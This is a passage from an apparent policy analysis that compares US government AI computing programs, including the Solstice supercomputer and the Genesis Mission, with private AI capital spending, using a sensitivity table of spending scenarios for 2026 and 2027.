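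The Genesis Mission is closer to this than to a Manhattan Project. Its challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid and detecting biological threats early. For some of these, a specialized model trained on the laboratories' own data may be more useful than the largest general model. Where a general model is better, the laboratories can buy access to one.

Solstice could also train fairly large models. By Berg and Ho's method, the whole machine running for 100 days could do roughly two to seven times as much computing as went into Grok 3, the largest model of mid-2025, depending on how precise the arithmetic needs to be. The Department of Energy says researchers will use the Argonne machines to train "new frontier models" for open science. They could do so by 2025 standards if the companies sharing Solstice left them enough time, but the frontier will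 have moved by the time the machine is running.

Some public aims do require being at the frontier. A government that wants to know what the most dangerous models can do has to study those models rather than ones from eighteen months earlier. It could get access to them by law or by agreement with the labs, without training any models itself. A government that fears losing control of the labs, or that expects the first AGI to bring a decisive military advantage, will not be satisfied with models a year behind the frontier.

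### If private spending halves or keeps rising

The judgments on spending and computing depend on 2026 figures, which could be very different in a year. The table shows the results if the five companies' capital spending were half its expected 2026 level, and if it reached the $1.1 trillion analysts expect for 2027. The program rows show first-year computing budgets from the earlier test, as a percentage of one leading lab's computing bill.

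| | Capex halved | 2026 as expected | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capex, $ billions | about 390 | 777 | about 1,100 |
| Capex divided by the 2026 federal research budget | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| One leading lab's computing, $ billions | 20–25 | 40–50 | 57–71 |
| Program the size of the 2025 reconciliation research money | 40–50% | 20–25% | 14–18% |
| Program the size of the Manhattan Project's peak | 132–165% | 66–83% | 46–58% |
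| Program the size of Apollo's peak | 264–330% | 132–165% | 93–116% |
| Solstice and Equinox as a share of world AI computing | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

*The lab's bill and the world's purchases of AI chips are assumed to move in proportion to the five companies' capex. The last row assumes that both machines are running.*

The Manhattan-sized program is the only one whose rank against a leading lab changes between the first two columns. It is junior at 2026 levels and ahead if private spending halves. An Apollo-sized program is ahead of one lab in 2026 but only about level with it in 2027. A program funded with the reconciliation money is junior in every column, as is one funded with the few extra billion dollars a year that Congress might realistically provide. Even a program at Apollo's peak share of GDP, $244 billion in budget authority, is well below half the companies' total.

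The low and high columns both probably understate lab spending, which makes the state program look larger by comparison. Labs rent machines that cloud companies bought in earlier years, so halving new purchases wouldn't immediately halve a lab's bill. In the high case, the problem is that labs' bills have grown faster than total capex. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months are already near the top of the range for 2027, and OpenAI will easily exceed the range if its spending triples again.

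A state program would benefit more from a long plateau in private AI spending than from a single bad year for the companies. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. If private spending levels off after 2027, as the consensus forecast suggests, a program with steady appropriations would at least stop falling further behind.

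The government's legal powers are the same in every column, but a slump would change how much leverage they provide. Investors and lenders would pull back. Some cloud companies are already spending more cash than they earn, and labs with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments might need help to meet them. Idle machines would be cheap to rent. If Congress rescued AI companies as it rescued the banks in 2008, it could attach conditions that none of them would accept today.
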